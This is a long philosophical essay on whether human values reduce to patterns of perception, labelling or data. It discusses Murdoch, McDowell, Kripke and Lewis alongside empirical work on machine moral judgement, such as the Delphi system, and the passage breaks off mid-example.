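Perhaps a value is just a tendency to see and classify things in a certain way, with no further inner item behind it. When a woman looks at a photograph of a man smoking beside a pram and calls it "selfish", most people would assume that the word expresses a value she already held. On this view, her valuing consideration for others would consist in noticing the smoke drifting towards the pram, seeing it as a reason for the man to move, and classing his act with other selfish acts.

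The best argument for the claim that values are only patterns of perception and labelling is that it is hard to say what a further element would add. Suppose two neighbours notice the same things about other people, see them the same way and would classify every possible case alike, even in their private thoughts. If only one of them had the further element, neither could ever find out which. The claim also explains how people can hold values they cannot define, as the experts in Heinich's case studies do.

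The view that values are patterns of perception and labelling differs from the view that they are preferences, because a person has to see an act as cruel before she can rank it below a kind one. It also doesn't imply that a dataset of labels contains anybody's values, since any real dataset only samples the pattern. Several philosophers and AI researchers have defended parts of the view, though few would accept all of it.

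### How a child learns "cruel"

Suppose a four-year-old girl hears adults discuss four cases.

| Case | What the adults say | Hurting for fun? | Hurting without caring how it feels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother pulls the cat's tail and laughs | Cruel | Yes | Yes |
| A vet gives the cat an injection | Not cruel | No | No |
| A boy mimics a classmate's stammer to get a laugh | Cruel | Yes | Yes |
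| Her father trips over the cat in the dark and comforts it | Not cruel | No | No |

These cases eliminate some simple rules. "Cruel" cannot mean hurting an animal, because the vet hurts the cat and the boy hurts a person. It cannot mean causing pain either, because the injection is painful. But the rules in the last two columns both fit everything she has heard.

Then a neighbour goes away for the weekend and leaves his dog chained up without water. He gets no fun out of it, so he is cruel by the second rule but not by the first. Both rules fit the girl's four labels, just as many utility functions fit an economist's short list of purchases equally well. If she calls the neighbour cruel, as most adults would, she has drawn on something besides the labels.

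### Moral perception

The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that most of moral life consists of seeing things accurately. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman who finds her son's wife noisy, undignified and juvenile, but always behaves perfectly towards her. The woman knows that she may be snobbish and jealous, so she makes herself look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch supposes that the younger woman has emigrated or died, so the mother-in-law's outward behaviour does not change.

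The mother-in-law perceives a particular person, and the labels are the words she uses in her own thoughts. Murdoch thinks people learn such words, and learn to use them better, by patiently attending to things together with other people. A parent who crouches beside the girl and points to the dog's empty bowl is teaching her this way. The girl sees a thirsty dog and the neighbour sees a dog that can't run into the road, but they may not rank the same options differently.

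Murdoch meant the example as an objection to philosophers who located morality in observable choices, and it is also a problem for anyone collecting behavioural data. A record of the mother-in-law's visits, presents and polite remarks would look the same before and after her change of mind. A researcher could learn of the change only by asking her, and she would have good reason to answer tactfully.

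John McDowell developed a similar view in two essays from 1979 and 1981. He argued that a kind person knows what kindness requires through a sensitivity much like perception, and that no set of rules captures what she knows. He also doubted that an outsider who saw no point in calling things cruel could work out how to apply the word to new cases. Pulling a tail, mimicking a stammer and forgetting a water bowl may share nothing that someone could describe without already having the idea of cruelty. On this account, the girl learns the word by coming to share the adults' concern, and she cannot extend it to new cases as they do until she shares it.

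Neither philosopher would say that a value is just a habit of labelling. The mother-in-law's second view of her daughter-in-law is supposed to be an improvement, which makes sense only if her view can be right or wrong.

### Policies of attention

Joe Edelman, a philosopher and designer of social technology, tries to define the role of attention precisely enough to observe it. He defines a value as a kind of *attentional policy*, something a person regularly looks for when making a certain kind of choice. A shopper choosing breakfast might consider what each item costs, how filling it is, how she will feel afterwards and how much she will enjoy the taste. A researcher could check this by watching where she looks and what she puts back on the shelf.

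Edelman does not count all four as values in the full sense. The shopper looks at the cost because money is tight this month, and she would stop if she became rich. But she thinks her life would be worse if she never noticed how food tasted. Only policies of this second kind, which she regards as part of living well and not just as a means to something else, show what is meaningful to her.

On this view, a person perceives features of the options, and a word like "honesty" labels a more specific policy, such as watching for false impressions that a listener might form and correcting them. People adopt these policies at particular moments, sometimes because they admire someone who already has them. The girl may have picked up the policy of checking how things are for whoever is on the receiving end. Attention is limited, so policies compete for it. Someone who tries to be witty, precise and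 kind in the same sentence will probably neglect one of the three.

This makes values easier to study, and Edelman and his colleagues have since collected them from the public. But we can't tell kindness from cruelty by attention alone. A boy who mimics his classmate's stammer has listened to it closely, and an eye tracker might give him the same score as the classmate's best friend. We could say the boy's policy is to look for weak spots and the friend's is to look for ways to help, but then the difference lies in what each is looking for, and we still have to ask what they value.

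### Concepts with an emotional colouring

One way to mark the difference is to add feeling. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts from reinforcement learning's distinction between reward, which an agent receives now, and value, the reward it can expect from its present situation onwards. To learn efficiently, an agent has to treat situations with similar prospects as similar. Sotala suggests that human concepts exist partly to help with this, and that a human value is a concept covering situations that have brought rewards in the past. The concept takes on a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and people come to care about it for its own sake.

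Sotala finds support for this in a program that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program's internal representations of two screens were close together if the prospects for scoring were similar, even when the screens looked different. In people, feelings also seem to spread between related concepts. Someone who fears snakes may first refuse a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

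On this account, the girl perceives a situation through a concept, and the feeling is the label. Tail-pulling and mimicry look nothing alike, but both ended with somebody in distress and an angry adult. She forms a concept that covers both and comes to associate it with a bad feeling. When she hears about the dog, the concept applies and she has the same feeling. The boy may associate much the same concept with a good feeling, which would explain how he can be so attentive without being kind.

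The account fits some of what psychologists have found about moral judgement. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who slept together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most people condemned them immediately. Many cited the risk of birth defects, which the story had ruled out. This suggests that the verdict came from a feeling and the reasons came later.

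Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, and would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgements. Wanting and liking are also separate processes in the brain, and people can want something without liking it. Sotala therefore has to choose between them, and chooses liking because of an intuition that it is closer to what matters.

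A further difficulty is that people sometimes reject their own feelings. A man brought up to find gay couples disgusting may still feel disgust years after concluding that they are doing nothing wrong. Sotala could reply that the man has also acquired a bad feeling about prejudice. But these two feelings conflict, and their strength does not determine which one is his value, since the disgust may well be stronger.

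### Useful descriptions and real patterns

Alexey Turchin, who writes about the risks of AI, is more sceptical. In his account, an observer does the perceiving and labelling that the earlier accounts attribute to the person. The observer watches how someone behaves and sums it up as "she values kindness". Turchin compares this to describing a mountain with several summits, which one map might show as a single mountain and another as three. The description can be useful, but people's behaviour also depends on their situation, their mood and chance, as it did for the hurried seminarians. Turchin thinks values would actually exist only if someone could find them in the brain as explicit rules.

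That standard seems too strict. *Real Patterns* (1991), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes a better one. One of its examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some groups of five cells, known as gliders, reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules are defined only in terms of cells. But anyone who spots a glider can predict, without working out the state of any cell, that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps if nothing gets in its way. Dennett considers a pattern real if it allows a shorter description than a complete list of the details, even when the short description contains some errors.

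By this test, the girl's concern for suffering is real if "she minds when others get hurt" is shorter than a list of her reactions to a hundred cases and predicts those reactions correctly often enough to be useful, even if nobody finds a rule in her brain.

Dennett accepted that two observers might see different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which was right. Armstrong and Mindermann's results make this more troubling, because opposite accounts of what a smoker wants can be almost equally short and fit her behaviour equally well. Dennett's test therefore shows that her behaviour has a real pattern, but not whether smoking is her aim or her mistake. Values seem to exist, contrary to Turchin's claim, but he seems right that a record of behaviour may not contain exactly one set of them.

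### The Delphi experiment

If holding a value is largely a matter of classifying cases, a machine should be able to learn at least that much from enough labelled cases. A team based mainly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried this with a system called Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues first described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and later published a revised version of the work in a journal as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

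The team combined 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations from four existing datasets and used them to train a language model that already had some common-sense knowledge. The people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated white Americans doing paid work online. The team took the approach from a 1951 essay by the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases instead of starting from principles.

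Delphi gave sensible answers to many situations it had not seen before. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Throwing a ball was okay, but throwing a meatball was rude. The team then compared Delphi's answers with people's labels on examples kept out of the training data.

| System | Share of answers that matched people's labels |
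|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, given some examples first | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, given no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, given no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, given no examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach moral judgement explicitly, but their comparison gives Delphi an advantage because it had trained on labels from the same datasets as the test. GPT-3 gained more than 22 percentage points from seeing a few examples, so it probably trailed partly because it was unfamiliar with how these labellers answered. The comparison also includes no model newer than GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

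Delphi already reached 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. So few labels can't have supplied most of its information about bears, children and meatballs. Like the girl, it already had a way of grouping cases before it was given the labels, which in Delphi's case came from its earlier training on text.

The public sent the online version of Delphi more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how visitors easily got it to make racist and sexist statements and to endorse genocide. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and objected only when the amount was $15 billion. Within days the team added a disclaimer to the site, and soon afterwards terms that visitors had to accept.

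The team later tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that combined a human right with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3 per cent of them overall, and 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, Delphi rejected 0.2 per cent overall. Some of the original errors may reflect an ambiguity, since the first wording can also be read as a claim that poor people can exercise the right in practice, and many cannot. Delphi also captured little about the norms of other cultures. It classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

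To reduce these errors, the team collected new labels for queries that Delphi had got wrong, mainly ones about social justice, which lowered the figure from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a version that combined Delphi's answers with ten moral rules, such as a rule against killing. Rawls had reached a similar conclusion by 1971, arguing that principles and people's judgements should correct each other. But if values are just patterns of labelling, such corrections have no obvious basis, because there is nothing beyond the labels to check them against.

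*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to the project more generally. Jiang's team described Delphi as a model of what people judge, not of what is right. The critics reply that a machine that gives moral verdicts creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intended. They add that the team's tables marked some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct, in the opinion of three of the authors. The published version of the Delphi paper more carefully describes the model as predicting the judgements of participants in the United States.

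Delphi is evidence against the strongest reading of McDowell's argument. It presumably had no concern for bears or children, yet it extended moral words to new cases much as people do. A defender of McDowell could say that it relied on the concern of the millions of people whose writing it had learned from. It also had trouble with cases that a person who understood the point of the words would have got right, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

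Delphi's task also left out most of what Murdoch meant by perception, because somebody had already looked at each situation, picked out what mattered and put it into a short sentence. Once a person has written "leaving a dog chained up without water", the classification is easy. The neighbour failed earlier, when he packed his car without thinking about the dog's water bowl.

### Seeing the same cases as similar

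A learner that groups cases as people do should need fewer labels to acquire their values. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. They asked 200 people how similar the actions in each pair were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, which included morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty.

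A simple learning program then chose among the actions and received people's average rating of each choice. It estimated the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar actions, using similarities supplied by a language model. Suppose stealing the quarter scores 10 and buying a coffee scores 80. If the unpaid taxi ride is rated four times as similar to the theft as to the coffee, the program might estimate 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24 and avoid the ride. If taxis are instead grouped with coffee, because people pay for both, the program might reverse the weights, estimate 66 and choose the ride.

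Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with similarities from about twenty language models. They trained the program on half of the actions and tested it on the rest. The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the program did on the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, and lower but still positive for eight of the other scales, down to 0.23 for how enjoyable an action was. The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities gave no benefit. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends so much on who is doing it.

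Two further experiments by Wynn and colleagues make it less likely that the correlation across models only reflects better models being better at everything. When they gradually mixed human similarity judgements into each model's own, the program improved for every model. When they replaced the similarities with ones based only on the length of each description, the program did much worse. In 1,000 choices among new actions, it chose an action that people had rated as more bad than good 438 times, compared with 18 times when it used the human similarities.

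The first 200 people were asked only how similar the actions were, not about morality, but their answers still helped a machine learn nine different scales. Murdoch would have expected this, since on her view people do not first see a neutral world and then evaluate it. But the actions came from a dataset about justice, so people may have mentioned moral differences only because those were the most obvious.

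The study has other limits. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging 20 ratings for each score hides any disagreement between them. Scales such as popularity are not values in any ordinary sense. When Wynn and colleagues let nine chatbots choose directly from the written descriptions, most made almost no immoral choices, and the correlation fell to 0.1. The researchers attributed this to the chatbots' training on human preferences.

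Other work suggests the same. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which is mainly about everyday objects, cites several studies in which models with more human-like representations learned from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar ones.

Developers now mostly train values into general-purpose models instead of building a separate judge like Delphi, so it matters how learning one value affects others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy. They tested each copy on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflicted, to see how far training on one value had moved it towards or away from the others.

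They tried to predict these side effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Their best methods compared what happened inside a model when it processed responses that upheld a value and responses that violated it, and reached a moderate correlation of 0.45. In these models, then, the way the model handles particular cases predicts how a value will spread to other values considerably better than the value's definition does.

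This supports the idea that a value is a pattern in how someone treats cases rather than a formula they apply. But the similarities came from the models, and the experiment did not test whether people's values are connected in the same way. Another language model did the scoring, so the results also depend partly on how that model interprets each value.

### How far people agree on the labels

All of these experiments treat people's labels as the standard. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pretnar Žagar describes researchers' attempt to create such a standard for political speech. They took 140 parliamentary speeches that mentioned AI, 20 in each of seven sets from different countries or language communities, and asked colleagues to label the relevant sentences with up to three values from a list of 67. The Finnish and Slovenian speeches each had more than one labeller. Agreement was poor on every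 measure except Cohen's kappa for the Finnish speeches, which was only slightly better.

In one speech, a British member of parliament who hated driving said that many of her colleagues saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, and asked them to think of people for whom driving is a chore. A labeller might choose "progress", "efficiency" or "convenience" for the speaker, and "autonomy" or "safety" for her colleagues. Pretnar Žagar observes that "independence" could fit both sides, since her colleagues want independence from AI and the speaker would gain it through AI.

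The experiment was small, and its design made agreement difficult. There are 50,184 ways to choose up to three values from 67, so exact matches were bound to be rare, although the researchers gave credit for partial ones. The experiment does not show that people generally disagree about values. Delphi could hardly have matched 92.8 per cent of its labels if the people who supplied them had disagreed this much. People probably agree more readily that an act is wrong than on which value it violates.

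The reasons for the disagreement matter more than its size. Some labellers chose "compassion" where others might have chosen "empathy". One left 7 of 20 speeches without a label, while a colleague found values in most of them. The labellers also had not settled whether to label the speaker's values or those of the people she was talking about. Labellers who care about the same things could still disagree in each of these ways.

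This counts against the simplest version of the theory, on which the label is the value. That version implies that a labeller who wrote "empathy" and one who wrote "compassion" hold different values, even if they would comfort the same people on the same occasions. The version that identifies a value with the whole pattern handles this case better. A researcher could ask both labellers to sort fifty cases into piles without using words. If the piles matched, the disagreement was about vocabulary, but if one labeller put the chained dog with the injection and the other put it with the pulled tail, they would see cruelty differently.

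The theory also needs some way for a label to be wrong. Suppose the girl calls the vet cruel. If the label is all there is to her value, she can have an unusual value but cannot be mistaken. But if she takes the word back once someone explains what the injection is for, her first label did not fit the rest of her own pattern. The mother-in-law's second look at her daughter-in-law corrected her labels in a similar way. This account of error works for individuals who would change their minds if they knew more or paid closer attention, but not for a village where everyone has always left dogs chained up without water, knows exactly how thirsty they get, and sees nothing cruel in it.

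## Whether a value is anything more than data

A visitor who thinks the villagers are wrong about their dogs must believe there is more to cruelty than how the villagers label cases. It is harder to say how much more, because the claim that values reduce to data may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that data can *predict* values. An observer with enough records of what the villagers do and say could work out how they would judge a new case. A stronger claim is that data *fix* values. Here the data include everything that people would do, say and feel in circumstances that never arise, such as after years of reflection. According to this claim, all these facts together make it true that people value one thing and not another. The strongest claim is that values *are* the data, so that the villagers' valuing something consists only of entries in a record.

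An election shows how the claims differ. The ballots determine who wins, but the winner is a person, not a set of ballots. If a court can overturn the result, the ballots do not determine the winner, but a pollster can still predict who will win from a sample of voters.

Hardly anyone would say that a value is a set of actual records, since a woman who loses her receipts still cares about her health. But developers act as if values were records when they treat a dataset of labels as the final standard for judging a machine.

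### Facts, oughts and open questions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "The dogs are thirsty" and "the villagers could bring them water" do not entail that the villagers ought to bring it. That conclusion follows only with a further premise that already contains an "ought", such as that people ought to relieve suffering when they easily can.

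Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, uses Hume's gap to argue against every method that learns values from behaviour, claiming that no amount of behavioural data can distinguish a deep commitment from a whim, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the AI's future answers. This seems too strong, since asking again a month later would help to distinguish a whim from a commitment, and explaining the options would expose a misunderstanding. All of these are facts about the person, and Hume's gap does not separate one kind of fact from another. It arises only when someone infers from "people value honesty" that "the machine ought to be honest".

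A designer can supply the missing premise by assuming that the machine ought to serve people's values and that a utility function represents them. The data are then needed only to supply the function's values. Spizzirri answers that this moves the gap, because choosing a utility function is itself a normative commitment that looks like a technical one. This gives designers good reason to state and defend their premises, but no reason to doubt that data can predict what people value.

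G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good" cannot be defined as any natural property. If "good" just meant "what people would choose", then asking "people would choose this, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The question is not pointless, and Moore argued that the same is true for any other natural property. *Naturalism in Metaethics* (Suikkanen, 2016) describes how this *open question argument* led philosophers to reject the simple definitions of moral words that some had offered.

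The usual reply is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Before chemists discovered water's composition, anyone could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. The PhilPapers summary of *the naturalistic fallacy* distinguishes three moves that philosophers have condemned under that name: defining moral concepts in natural terms, identifying moral properties with natural ones, and deriving an "ought" from an "is". Moore's question is a fair test of a definition but a poor test of whether two properties are the same, which is what someone who thinks that data determine values might claim.

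Moore's defenders have a better argument. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson 2015), the most influential of them appeal to the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. A chemist who learns that water is H₂O need not do anything about it, but a villager who concludes that leaving the dog thirsty is wrong seems to have settled, at least in part, what to do. Anyone who identifies wrongness with a fact about people's reactions has to explain why that fact should matter to the person deciding.

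### What people would value under better conditions

*Dispositional* theories meet this demand by tying value to what people would themselves want. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then had to say what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't does not value smoking. Something is a value if people would want to want it under ideal conditions, which means after imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. This link to people's own desires explains why values matter to them. It also explains why Moore's question stays open. Few people know what they would want after imagining something fully, so they can always sensibly wonder whether they have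 got it right.

Peter Railton offered a related account of what is good for a particular person. In his 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his condition would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids, and Railton holds that this makes them good for him.

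On accounts like these, data determine values, provided that the data include reactions nobody has ever had. A record of what Lonnie reaches for cannot be the same thing as his good, because he reaches for the milk, which is bad for him. Prediction also becomes harder, because nobody has ever observed a fully informed person. The closest substitute is to record how people's wants change as they learn more and guess where those changes would end.

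Critics doubt that anyone can describe the ideal conditions without relying on a view of what is valuable. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that what counts as "full information" always depends on outside judgements about human flourishing. Suppose that a Lonnie who knew every way food can make people ill would be too frightened to want the actual Lonnie to eat anything. If we leave that knowledge out because fear would distort his advice, we have used a view of good advice to define what is good for Lonnie. Lewis can avoid this circle, because vivid imagination is a psychological condition that we can describe without moral words. But he then has to accept whatever people would want after imagining it vividly, even if some of it is not decent.

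Lewis left open who "we" are. He suggested that someone who calls a thing a value hopes to speak for all of humanity but, if that fails, settles for speaking for a smaller group, and in the end perhaps only for themselves. On this view, the visitor to the village hopes that the villagers would also mind about the dogs if they imagined the thirst properly. If they would not, the visitor can still speak for other people.

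### Finitely many labels, endlessly many rules

Suppose that a regulator labels the explanations that banks' computers give when they refuse a loan.

| Explanation | Label | Is it clear? | Is it clear, and the real reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You missed four payments last year", which was why | Transparent | Yes | Yes |
| Nine pages of figures | Not transparent | No | No |
| No explanation | Not transparent | No | No |
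| "You missed four payments last year", which played no part in the decision | ? | Yes | No |

As with the girl's cases of cruelty, two rules fit all the labels so far but give different answers for the next case. The regulator may never have chosen between them, because earlier computers could not make up a plausible reason. Spizzirri treats transparency similarly, as a word whose meaning split once machines could give clear explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

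A fourth label would eliminate one of these rules, but others would survive, such as "clear, and the real reason, except on 29 February". As *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) explains, a record of how people use a word is always finite, and no finite number of cases determines how to use it in all circumstances. The point comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and its best-known version is in Saul Kripke's 1982 book.

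Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results except that the answer is 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Asked for 68 plus 57, she should answer 125 if she meant addition all along and 5 if she meant quaddition. She is sure she meant addition, and Kripke asks what fact about her makes this true. Her past answers don't, because they fit both rules. Nor does an instruction in her head such as "count both heaps together", because "count" could also stand for something that changes at 57. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) states the general problem that any interpretation of a rule can itself be interpreted in different ways, so interpretations alone cannot settle how to follow the rule correctly.

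Kripke gives two reasons why the fact that she would have said 125 if asked doesn't settle what she meant. First, some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them correctly. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. A boy who regularly forgets to carry the one is adding badly rather than correctly performing some other operation. What he would say is therefore different from what he should say, given what he means.

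This argument defeats the claim that a value is a list of labels, because a list doesn't determine which label the next case should get. It also threatens the claim that data determine values, since that claim relied on dispositions to determine them, though Lewis's and Railton's accounts are somewhat less vulnerable because they count only reactions under ideal conditions. The argument does little to undermine prediction, because every forecast extends a finite record, and a forecaster who assumes addition rather than quaddition will almost always be right.

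Wittgenstein himself answered this by looking at the practice around the person. She means addition because other people taught her, check her sums and correct them. In one of his thought experiments, a god creates an exact copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. A man in it makes the same marks as an English mathematician doing a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether we would have to call this calculating, since we could imagine a past and future for the man in which the same marks would be something else.

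*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate and correct what one does. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) is more cautious. It reports that simulated agents developed a consistent code for communicating with each other during training, though nobody had given them a rule. According to the paper, whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave as if they did depends on one's philosophical commitments, and "the structural facts are the same either way".

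The appeal to practice does not take us beyond data, because lessons and corrections can also be recorded, but it does imply that a list of labels is the wrong record to keep. Writing a value down as a principle does not solve the problem either. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies Wittgenstein's argument to rules that people give to machines, and warns that an advanced machine may find valid readings that nobody would approve of. Sometimes, too, practice does not yet settle whether a value applies to a new case. Before anyone had seen a computer invent a reason, there may have been no fact about whether "transparent" covered it, and regulators would have had to decide.

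### Whether cruelty has a describable shape

The four-year-old who learned "cruel" from a handful of cases could apply it to the case of a thirsty dog. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that abilities like hers need an explanation. Since nobody can encounter every cruel act in advance, they argue, anyone who learns from a few examples to apply the word correctly to new cases must have recognised something that cruel acts have in common.

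Their opponents are *moral particularists*, who doubt that morality rests on general principles. Many particularists hold that cruelty is *shapeless*, meaning that no description in neutral terms, without words like "cruel" or "unkind", picks out all cruel acts and nothing else. McDowell argued that nothing guarantees that such a description exists. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from the philosopher Simon Kirchin. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it can be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk. Even then, sharing can be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

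Jackson and his colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar case. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then think it wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each time, a neutral piece of information changes our judgement. Jackson and his colleagues reason that if neutral facts control our judgements this closely, some pattern must connect the two, even if that pattern is a long list of alternatives.

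*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) collects the replies. Jay Garfield objects that a pattern people can learn would have to be fairly short, yet nobody has stated one even for the word "game". Jonathan Dancy, a radical particularist, cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people take longer to recognise a penguin as a bird than to recognise a robin as one. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones instead of checking for a feature that all birds share. McDowell himself thinks the cases belong together because of how people who share a way of life respond to them. In Tsu's example, a grown man in colourful costume dances for his aged parents, and Chinese onlookers see an act of filial piety. An outsider could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why they counted as filial piety.

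These replies work against the idea that a learner must have found a single common feature or a principle that someone could write down. They work less well against patterns in general. Resemblance to typical cases is a pattern that a computer can measure. "Whatever people with this upbringing respond to in this way" is also a pattern, and the responses are themselves data. McDowell's view therefore conflicts much more with a neutral definition of cruelty than with the claim that all possible data together determine what people value.

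Väyrynen also separates a weak version of shapelessness from a strong one. The weak version is that knowing what "cruel" means does not give anyone a neutral description of cruel acts. That is plausible, but knowing what "water" means does not give anyone its chemical formula either. The strong version is that no neutral description of cruel acts exists. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for this, and points out that "painful" and some biological terms for body structures seem equally hard to define in other words. Shapelessness would therefore not set values apart from the rest of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), settling the strong version would take more than thinking about what the words mean.

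### What a successful classifier would settle

In 1999, Dancy responded to a challenge from Jackson and his colleagues by suggesting that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. His reply to them, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, appeared the same year. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion with a very small network. Each case described Jack or Jill killing the other or letting the other die, with one of six motives and one or more of eight consequences. Guarini trained the network to sort 59 cases into permissible and impermissible, and tested it on 267 others.

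The network developed its own measure of similarity while learning to sort the cases, though nobody had specified which ones were alike. In one case, which resembled an abortion after rape, someone kills to escape a burden that another person has forced on them. The network classed this case as impermissible, yet by one measure its internal representation of the case was closer to those of the permissible cases. People do something similar when an analogy makes them doubt a verdict they still hold.

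Guarini argues against Dancy that *contributory* principles describe the network best. On such principles, killing always counts against an act and self-defence always counts in favour, though their weight can vary. This is a reasonable account of the network but weak evidence about morality, because Guarini supplied the motives and consequences as ready-made phrases and so had already chosen which features could matter.

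If a much larger program matched people's use of "cruel" in every new case anyone tried, this would confirm what Delphi's results had already suggested, that a program can predict how people apply such a word without sharing their concern. But Jackson and McDowell could still disagree, since the program might have learned what cruel acts have in common or how people like us respond to them, and anyone who looked inside it for a principle would find billions of numbers.

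The program's success would also depend on whose labels it matched. If its makers trained it on the villagers' labels, it would match them perfectly and class the chained dogs as well treated.

### When a whole society gets it wrong

*Against Coercion* (2026) considers what would follow if moral truth were objective, as mathematical truth seems to be. A correct proof is correct whether a human, a machine or an extraterrestrial finds it. If morality is like that, a list of human values can contain errors, as a list of sums can, and a machine that reasoned well enough might correct them. The paper grants that nobody has settled what the moral truths are or how to discover them. This considerably weakens the comparison with mathematics, where people know how to check a sum.

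The argument can persuade even people who do not believe in moral truths of that kind. Societies that once accepted slavery came to reject it, and most people regard the change as a correction. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model containing only preferences would record the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary shift, no different from a shift towards accepting it.

A dispositional theorist can explain the correction. Many defenders of slavery had false beliefs about the people they enslaved and avoided imagining their lives. If they would have rejected slavery after learning the truth and imagining it vividly, they were wrong by the standard of their own reactions. This explains many historical cases without appealing to mysterious facts, but it may not explain why a slaveholder who understood everything and still preferred the money was wrong.

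The villagers show the same difficulty more clearly, because they have no false beliefs to correct. Lewis's visitor can hope that they have never really imagined the thirst. If they have, and still don't mind, a moral realist will say that they are wrong anyway, while a relativist will say that they and the visitor have different values and that there is nothing further to be right about. The realist and the relativist already agree about all the villagers' reactions, so no further record of them could decide between the two positions.

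Part of the disagreement goes away, however, if we separate what the villagers value from what is valuable. An observer can be right that the dogs' thirst doesn't matter to the villagers, even if the villagers are wrong that it doesn't matter. The argument from error therefore doesn't rule out that data determine what a person cares about, but it counts against letting what people care about settle how a machine should treat dogs.

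### Values as hidden quantities

People also make mistakes about what they value. Someone may say "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but that was my parents' idea". John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, take such remarks literally in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. In their view, a person's values are a hidden quantity, and the person has beliefs about them that change as evidence comes in. The evidence is reward signals in the brain, which people notice as feelings such as pleasure and disgust.

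Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. The first mouthful is delicious, so the eater concludes that escamoles are good. On learning that they are ant larvae, the eater feels disgusted and revises the estimate downwards. But the eater then realises that almost any insect in the mouth would cause disgust, whether or not eating it went against anything the eater values. The disgust now has another explanation, so it counts for less as evidence.

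As an example with invented numbers, suppose the eater starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that escamoles conflict with their values. If disgust is 90 per cent likely when a food conflicts with their values and 10 per cent likely when it doesn't, feeling disgust raises the probability of a conflict to 90 per cent. If the food is an insect, disgust might be 95 per cent likely with a conflict and 80 per cent likely without one. Feeling disgust then raises the probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent.

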